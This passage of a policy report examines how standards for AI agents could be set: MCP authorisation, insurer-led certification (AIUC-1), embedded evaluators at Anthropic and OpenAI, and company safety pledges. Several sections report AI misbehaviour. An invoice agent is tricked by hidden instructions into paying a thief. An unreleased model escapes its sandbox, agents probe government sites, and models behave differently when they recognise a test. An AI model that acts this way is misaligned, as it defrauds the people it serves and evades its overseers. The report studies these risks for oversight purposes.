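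Under MCP's rules, the agent can instead act on behalf of a particular person, such as the finance manager. When the client first contacts the purchasing database, the server refuses the request, directs the client to an authorisation server and lists the permissions needed, called scopes. The client then opens a page in the manager's browser, where she signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to each later request, so the agent never needs her password.

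The token works only at the server named in it, so a thief could not use the database token at the bank. It also covers only the approved scopes, such as permission to read orders but not edit them. MCP's maintainers recommend but do not require short-lived tokens, which reduce the damage from a leak. If the server runs on the same computer as the agent, the client should skip this procedure and use credentials already stored there.

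When the agent is ready to pay, the bank's server refuses again because paying needs a further scope, and the client sends the manager a new request. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, considers this process, called step-up authorisation, particularly useful for agents because their long tasks may need extra privileges as new information arrives. However, the client should request its earlier scopes again along with the new one to avoid losing them. Unless the authorisation server grants less, the agent could therefore end a long day with every permission it had needed at any point. Booth and colleagues leave open how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

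Scopes are also rather coarse. "May create payments", for example, does not limit a payment to €500 or to a particular supplier. An OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets a request state the amount and the recipient, but MCP's authorisation rules do not build on it. The bank or the company's own software would have to enforce the limit.

Next, the invoice agent sends the bank details to the specialist agent for checking. It should not hand over its own token, because the specialist could then do everything the invoice agent can do, and the bank could not tell them apart. MCP forbids a server that calls another system from passing on the token it received, and requires a separate token issued for that system. An older OAuth extension, RFC 8693, lets a program exchange one token for another that names both the person whose authority it carries and the agent now using it.

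This works reasonably well for one handover. If the specialist calls a third agent, the new token can list the earlier agents, but under RFC 8693 the receiving system must not consider them when deciding whether to grant access. WorkOS, which sells identity software, warns that how to pass authority down a chain of agents remains an open question. The supplier's agent is even harder to handle because it belongs to another company, and NIST's proposed project leaves untrusted outside agents for later.

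After the payment, the authorisation server can show that the manager approved the scope, the bank can show which client used the token and for how much, and the specialist's owner can show that it completed the check. An investigator would have to combine these records, which the three organisations may keep in different forms, and still might not find why the agent chose that account. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can keep a tamper-proof log of their actions and intentions, and how to link that log to a person's approval. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), whose sign-in standard builds on OAuth, told NIST that users and agents expect more detail from identity systems than those systems can yet provide.

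### Proof that a person agreed to the purchase

The case for going further is strongest for purchases, where the seller has never met the buyer or the buyer's agent. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, argues that no merchant or bank can reliably distinguish an agent's legitimate purchase from a malicious one unless it can trace the purchase cryptographically to a person's approval.

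Shikiar sets three requirements. Every agent needs a lasting, verifiable identity that shows who deployed it. Every transaction needs limits set by the person the agent acts for. That person must be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time, and every action must be traceable to them. He wants the industry to build on open standards, and cites Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions. The first published version of Google's protocol uses signed "mandates" to record what the user asked for and what the agent put in the cart.

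Suppose an office manager signs a mandate for an AI agent to buy printer paper for up to €200. The seller can verify her signature and the limit before accepting the order, and she can't easily deny later that she signed. If a thief takes over the agent and orders a €900 phone, the seller should refuse. But the signature proves only that she approved the limit, and she may have done so without reading it. Revoking the mandate can help prevent further purchases but doesn't undo one already made.

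Shikiar also points out that the United States kept magnetic-stripe payment cards for years after other countries had moved to chips, a better standard. In October 2015, the card networks gave American shops a stronger reason to switch when they began charging losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side had not adopted chips. An open standard for purchases by agents might need a similar push from someone who controls the money.

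### A protocol that spread before its security was settled

MCP's history is the best evidence against leaving safety to protocol engineers. The first version had no authorisation procedure. The maintainers added one in March 2025, as *Atlas survey* (2026) recounts, but it made each MCP server issue its own tokens. In June they moved that job to separate authorisation servers and banned MCP servers from passing tokens on. They revised the procedure again in November, when developers had already been connecting agents to real accounts for a year.

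Some products built in the meantime were dangerous. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a critical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that helped clients that could not yet sign in to remote servers by themselves. Developers had downloaded it more than 437,000 times. During sign-in, a malicious server could send the program a specially written address and run commands on the user's computer. The program's developer released a fix. The flaw was in the program, not in MCP's text, but people needed the program because MCP had spread faster than support for its sign-in procedure.

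Nalley acknowledges the wider problem. Ordinary OAuth relies on developers registering their application with a service in advance, while MCP lets clients and servers connect without any earlier relationship. Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, explains that attackers can use this to trick people into granting access. The maintainers keep repairing the protocol in response. They have introduced identity documents that a client publishes at its own web address, and Nalley says they have also proposed trusted registries and conformance tests, among other solutions. Tabata adds that agents mostly raise problems that identity specialists have handled for years, and that the July revision clarifies how to apply the known solutions.

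This is a good answer to the charge of carelessness. Real use exposed weaknesses that a committee might have missed, and the maintainers corrected them within months. It is less convincing about who should bear the risk in the meantime, since the users whose accounts were exposed had not agreed to test a draft. Popularity also makes later repairs harder. The July revision keeps an outdated registration method so that older systems keep working. It also recommends but does not require that sign-in services identify themselves in each reply, and a future revision should make this check against impersonation compulsory.

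Authorisation is still optional, as it was in the Model Context Protocol (2025) revision. Buyers therefore can't tell from a vendor's statement that its agent "supports MCP" whether any of these protections are in place. They have to ask which revision the product follows, whether authorisation is on, and who has tested it.

### A valid token and a bad payment

Suppose the fraudulent invoice with hidden white text reaches an agent that follows every rule. The manager has approved payments, the token names the right bank and has not expired, and the amount is below the limit. The agent reads the hidden instruction and pays the thief. The payment passes every check in the protocol because the checks cover only permission to pay, not the reason for paying. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

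Engineers can reduce the risk by having the company's payment server reject any account that a person has not confirmed, whatever the model decides. Some filings to NIST took this view and did not count "the model will refuse" as a control. Such a rule is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but for the same reason it can't improve that judgement. The agent could still pay a confirmed supplier for goods that arrived broken, or pay a large bill three weeks early when the company needs the cash for wages. The manager gave it permission to do both, and no protocol can determine whether either payment was wise.

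## Standards set by auditors and insurers

When the invoice agent pays a thief, an insurer may bear the loss. An insurer can set conditions before it covers an agent and have an auditor check that they are met. Supporters of this approach, known as private assurance, want auditors and insurers to write the standards for agents. The approach has a long record with electrical appliances, but the main scheme for agents dates only from 2025, and some large insurers have prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

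### Why an insurer might get the standard right

Suppose 1,000 companies use agents to pay invoices, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing €100,000 to a misdirected payment. An insurer would expect to pay out €2,000 a year per company and might charge €2,500 to cover its costs and profit.

The insurer then adopts a standard, which might forbid agents from paying any account that a person has not confirmed. An auditor tests each agent against the standard and certifies those that pass. If the insurer expects certified agents to fail half as often, it can charge their users €1,500. The discount encourages companies to choose certified agents and vendors to seek certification.

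The insurer then learns from claims whether it was right. If certified agents fail as often as the others, the insurer collects €1,500 per company and pays out €2,000, so it has to tighten the standard or raise its price. If it demands a €5,000 audit that prevents only €200 of losses, its customers will find another insurer. It also learns how agents fail by investigating claims. After several agents have followed instructions hidden in an invoice, the insurer can add that attack to the next round of tests.

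None of the other possible authors has quite this incentive. NIST, for example, loses no money when its advice is too weak.

Cyber insurance offers some evidence that insurers improve their requirements only after expensive losses show them which safeguards matter. For years, many cyber insurers asked customers few questions and competed on price. When ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised premiums, and many began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

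### What made Underwriters Laboratories work

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, cites precedents from the history of insurance. According to Fortune (2025), the company says that Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in response to house fires, that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of the insurance industry to test appliances, and that car insurers later developed crash-test standards.

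UL is the closest precedent. Electric lighting was new and caused fires, and insurers paid for the damage. In 1893 they sent an electrical inspector, William Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory, which became UL. It published its first safety standard, for fire doors, in 1903, and soon afterwards began inspecting the factories that made products carrying its label.

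Several things helped UL succeed. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn what caused them, and a laboratory could reproduce those causes, for example by overheating a wire until its insulation burned. Factory inspections showed whether the maker was still building the product that UL had tested. Local inspectors, building codes and later the US workplace-safety regulator also came to call for approval from a laboratory like UL. So although private insurers started UL, its label got some of its force from public rules.

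An AI agent is harder to certify than a lamp, which changes little after it leaves the factory and faces electrical hazards that don't adapt to the test. The vendor of an invoice agent can switch models overnight, and thieves will look for attacks that the testers missed.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to address these problems. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that it has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It covers risks specific to agents, including prompt injection and unauthorised actions, that the usual security certificates leave out. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for AIUC-1, gives 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

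A vendor undergoes a full audit every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter. In the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, representatives of AIUC and the audit firm Schellman describe three kinds of evidence: thousands of simulated attacks, technical controls checked through code review, and written policies. AIUC also updates the framework every quarter, faster than any ISO committee could, but each update makes this year's certificate harder to compare with last year's.

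Schellman was the first accredited auditor. The British standards body BSI now also audits operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page from a company that sells preparation for the tests, reports that the automation company UiPath was certified on 9 March. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, lists Salesforce, JPMorgan, Oracle and Databricks among the other members. Membership shows interest in the scheme, but not that a company's own agents have passed the tests.

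For the buyer of the invoice agent, AIUC-1 is more useful than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because testers have attacked the agent itself. The buyer still has to check what the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for these details, the model version and the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also warns that a vendor may be able to satisfy some safety and society controls with documents alone.

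The larger difficulty is AIUC's commercial interest. It writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. No outside accreditation body checks AIUC, although one would check a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies inflated the ratings of the companies that paid them.

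AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because they lose money when a certified agent fails. This is a serious argument that the rating agencies could not have made, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. According to the podcast, the insurance goes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which investors provide the capital and specialist firms often sell policies for them on commission. A firm that earns mainly commissions gains from every certificate immediately, but bad claims hurt it only later, when the investors refuse to renew. Buyers could judge the founders' argument better if AIUC published its share of the losses.

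A certifier can stay credible even when the companies it assesses pay it, as manufacturers pay UL. UL has many customers and could lose them all if its label became worthless, so a false pass to keep one of them isn't worth the risk. A new certifier with only a few customers is more exposed to pressure from each. American car insurers avoided this conflict of interest by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which usually buys the cars it crashes from dealers and publishes the ratings even if manufacturers object. Insurers could fund tests of agents in the same way once they sell enough cover for agents to make it worthwhile.

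### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Most companies that use agents already have insurance, but their policies may not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because they may have to pay for a risk that a policy neither mentions nor excludes. But cover for payment fraud often depends on a thief having deceived an employee, so a company might not be covered if a thief deceives the agent that processes its invoices.

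Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to remove some of the doubt about coverage by excluding generative AI from general liability policies. They can do this with optional clauses from Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry. One clause excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which applies to almost any use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own.

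These clauses are optional, so a company must check its own policy to see whether it is covered. They matter for standards because an insurer that excludes a risk no longer has any reason to reduce it. But a company that loses its silent cover has a new reason to buy a specialised policy, whose seller will want to know how the agent performs.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI performance since 2018. It examines a system and pays if the results fall short of an agreed level. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI models, launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters that can pay when a chatbot or other AI tool makes costly mistakes. The customer may claim if the tool's accuracy has dropped well below the level Armilla measured at the start, but not for a single wrong answer. The buyer of the invoice agent would have to agree with the insurer in advance on how to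 count errors, so the policy would contain a small performance standard.

### Too few claims, or too many at once

Insurers set fire premiums using decades of claims. They have little comparable history for agents, and what they have may be misleading because last year's agents used different models. The insurer in the earlier example would not know that the chance of a loss was 2%. If it guessed 1% and charged accordingly, it could lose money for several years before it was sure the guess was wrong.

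Insurers have dealt with new risks before. They can start with low limits and short policies, charge extra for the uncertainty, and use test results in place of claims data. AIUC's quarterly tests supply such results. This approach works best for common errors, such as a misread account number, because measuring rare failures takes far more trials than most testers can run. It also assumes that the tests predict losses in use, which insurers can confirm only with claims data.

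Losses are harder to insure when they arrive together. If all 1,000 companies in the earlier example now use certified agents, each with a 1% chance of a €100,000 loss a year, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing €1 million. It collects €1.5 million in premiums. If the failures are independent, it will see more than twenty claims in fewer than one year in 500. The agents might instead all run on the same model, with a 1% chance each year that someone discovers an attack that works on every one of them. The average loss would still be €1 million a year, but in a year when someone finds the attack, the insurer would owe €100 million, far more than the €1.5 million it collects in premiums.

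Many agents share models, and many also share MCP, so one flaw could cause many claims at once. An insurer can limit its losses by capping its total payments, by refusing to cover too many users of one model, or by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. It could also charge less to customers whose payment software blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts, regardless of the model's output. Requiring that block would be a useful standard, but only those worried about many simultaneous claims have a strong reason to write it.

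Governments can share the cost of the largest losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a programme in which the federal government pays part of very large terrorism claims. A similar programme for AI could keep insurers in the market, but it would also weaken their incentive to set a stricter standard, because taxpayers would pay for some of the failures it might have prevented.

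An insurer can't lose more than its policy limits and its capital, so harm beyond those amounts gives it no extra reason to be careful. Harm for which nobody makes a claim doesn't either. An agent that unfairly rejects job applicants may cost an insurer nothing if the applicants never learn why. The case for having insurers write standards is therefore good for ordinary commercial losses, such as the invoice payment, but poor for catastrophes and for injuries to people who are unlikely to sue.

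### Licensing the people who check

Governments could keep private assessors but license them, rather than leave everything to the market. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private organisations to achieve them. AI companies would have to choose one of these organisations and pay for its supervision. The organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government monitored the results and withdrew licences from those that failed.

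SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, used a version of the idea. As first drafted, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury claims. The bill did not pass that year. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills in Congress rely on similar bodies.

When verifiers compete, companies might choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark say the government should measure outcomes and punish lax verifiers. This could plausibly work for failures that happen often. If the outcome to avoid is a rare disaster, a lenient verifier may look as good as a strict one for years.

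The United Kingdom is trying to develop a profession of AI assessors before it licenses anyone. Its science and technology department published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. An earlier government study had counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, most of which also did other work. The department found that buyers struggled to judge the quality of assurance, and that assessors lacked skilled staff and access to the systems they had to examine. It promised an £11 million innovation fund and said a group of experts would draft a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assessors need.

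The department saw professional certification of individual assessors as the most promising first step. It thought accrediting assurance firms was premature, because an accreditation body would need agreed standards to judge them against. The plan is sensible but slow. A British buyer may soon be able to check that an auditor is qualified, well before the auditor has a recognised test for an invoice agent.

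### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Assessors cannot learn everything from a finished product. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety laboratory Apollo Research, argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring, which an outsider can't see by questioning the model, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research sells its expertise in such tests and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

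In September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The White House accord later that month asked companies to use outside auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

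The terms differ a good deal. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes METR's at Anthropic, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out those at OpenAI:

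| Assessor and host | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact narrow, preset categories, such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, saved versions from training, and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
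| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR publishes its findings; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | One report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

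OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees helps evaluators find what they have overlooked. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company has not approved in advance. It also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

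OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also told assessors in September that it wanted time to fix problems before they published. Security researchers commonly allow this because an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company broke its own policy, because attackers can't exploit that.

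### What the public learned from the first report

In November, METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

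Access to the private version of Anthropic's report let METR suggest a correction that no outsider could have made. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

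But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, whereas its October announcement had limited redactions to preset categories. It explained that the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which is more than an ordinary audit report tells them about disagreements between auditor and client.

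Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment for this work, although the companies supply free computing. METR has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. These assessors therefore avoid the main conflict of interest in AIUC-1, but they depend on the companies for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to AI companies' employees, and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

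Transluce's agreement offers a partial remedy. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. It will record its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for assessors, so readers can compare them with conditions elsewhere. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry would do more, and so would an insurer that refused to cover a developer who expelled them.

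Even with better access, assessors would lack agreed tests. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Cotra's concern is a reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other researchers can work out better methods. It is also a reason not to base insurance prices on these assessments yet, since two competent teams could study the same model and reach different conclusions.

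## Whether companies keep standards they write themselves

AI companies can usually go back on the promises in their safety frameworks and the White House accord, just as Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Supporters of an industry body expect companies to keep these promises, while people who want legislation expect companies to abandon them when they become expensive.

If the rules that companies write for themselves are binding in practice, we would expect a company to follow them even when this delays a product or sends customers to a rival. If they aren't, we would expect companies to keep the promises that are easy to keep and weaken or ignore the rest as competition grows. A company that tests its models and publishes good results fits both predictions, so the most useful cases are those in which a company had something to lose by complying.

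### Scores for the 2023 and 2024 pledges

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, on topics such as outside testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

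The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

The scores on individual indicators fit the sceptics' prediction fairly well. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and eight scored zero on encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws.

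But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company has good reason to hide the details of its security from thieves. Other scores were too high, because companies whose models produced no images or audio got full marks for the promise to label them. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues trace much of this uncertainty to the White House, which created no way to monitor the commitments. They suggest that, six months after making such a pledge, companies publish a report on what they have done.

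Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR counted twelve frameworks, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, scored the twelve between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. SaferAI graded the companies' promises rather than their conduct, but outsiders can rarely show that a company has broken a vague promise.

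Some signatories of the Seoul commitments published their safety documents late. xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a revision within three months and took about six. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its safety documentation weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments. Google denied it.

### What developers disclose about their agents

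Those pledges mostly concerned models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 widely used agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. For each agent, the researchers recorded eight items on safety and evaluation, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

Developers cited a safety framework for half of the 30 agents, but only four agents had a system card (a report on tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just its model. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers could document third-party testing for only three. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items.

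The invoice agent would probably belong to the least open group, agents for business workflows. These agents lacked public information in 66% of the safety entries, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Their vendors tended to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and some developers may have run good tests and kept the results private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Few developers had promised to publish this information, so the Index is better evidence of how little companies volunteer than of broken promises. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found ample information about what agents could do but limited information about their safety, although it used a broader selection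 of agents.

### Promises that became expensive

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it promised to announce any such decision.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its policy had barred it from training more capable models until it had adequate safeguards ready. The new version dropped this as a unilateral commitment and added regular public reports on risk. The company argued that stopping while its competitors continued would not make anyone safer. This may be true, but Anthropic still softened a rule because its rivals had not accepted the same one, as the sceptics had predicted.

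OpenAI's pauses later that year are evidence to the contrary. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the incidents that led to a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

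A delayed release gives competitors time to win customers, so OpenAI's caution probably cost it some money. The cost of the training pauses is harder to estimate. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. If it could use the idle training machines to serve customers, the second pause cost it less than it might seem.

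It is also unclear whether any written rule required OpenAI to stop. The company acted after embarrassing incidents, and it announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its president was due at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that months before the Hugging Face break-in, staff concerns about security went unheeded while executives called for faster testing.

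OpenAI wrote most of its rules after the pauses. On 28 September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In November the company published more specific safeguards, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops a job automatically if a model gets online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI can stop when it is worried, but not yet that it will obey its new rules when it is less worried and a rival is about to release something better.

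### The accord's first deadlines

Companies that signed the September accord had no deadlines for two months, until they agreed the first ones with the White House task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

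None of these deadlines had passed by early December, and the first are fairly easy to meet. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, though the companies may need to appoint someone else as auditor. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the auditors have no deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover. Because the auditors report to each company's own board, the public may learn no more about compliance than it did after 2023.

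The task force used firmer language about incidents in October, when it told the companies to report them and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies have meanwhile continued to sign pledges. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among those that accepted ten more principles, drafted by a British foundation, in early December, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

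### Why nuclear operators obeyed their own inspectors

Other industries have tried self-policing for much longer. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

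INPO usually sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who watch people at work and would notice an operator skipping a step. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it shows them to members' chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other" in his 1994 history of INPO. Another serious accident at any plant might have led the public to demand that every plant close. Federal law also required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's insurance could pay. Most utilities had regional monopolies at the time, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor and gained no customers when another plant failed.

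The nuclear industry's mutual property insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant, and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, pressure from other utilities was not enough until the commission did so. INPO complained to the plant's owner for years about poor conduct there, with little effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

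Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the commission tightened its own rules over the same period. Inspectors from both INPO and the commission also failed to catch corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

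### What failed at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot examine every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The unit's employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing chose, paid and managed them.

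Boeing was in a hurry to build the 737 MAX because Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient rival. It also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the training proved necessary. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically.

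During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn the full extent of the change in time, and airlines' manuals did not explain the system. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Delegating safety checks to manufacturers had helped to produce safe aircraft for decades, so delegation alone does not explain the failure of the 737 MAX. The employees who checked the MAX depended on Boeing, which wanted it approved. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, which a congressional committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA could stop the aircraft but relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed to decide whether to do so.

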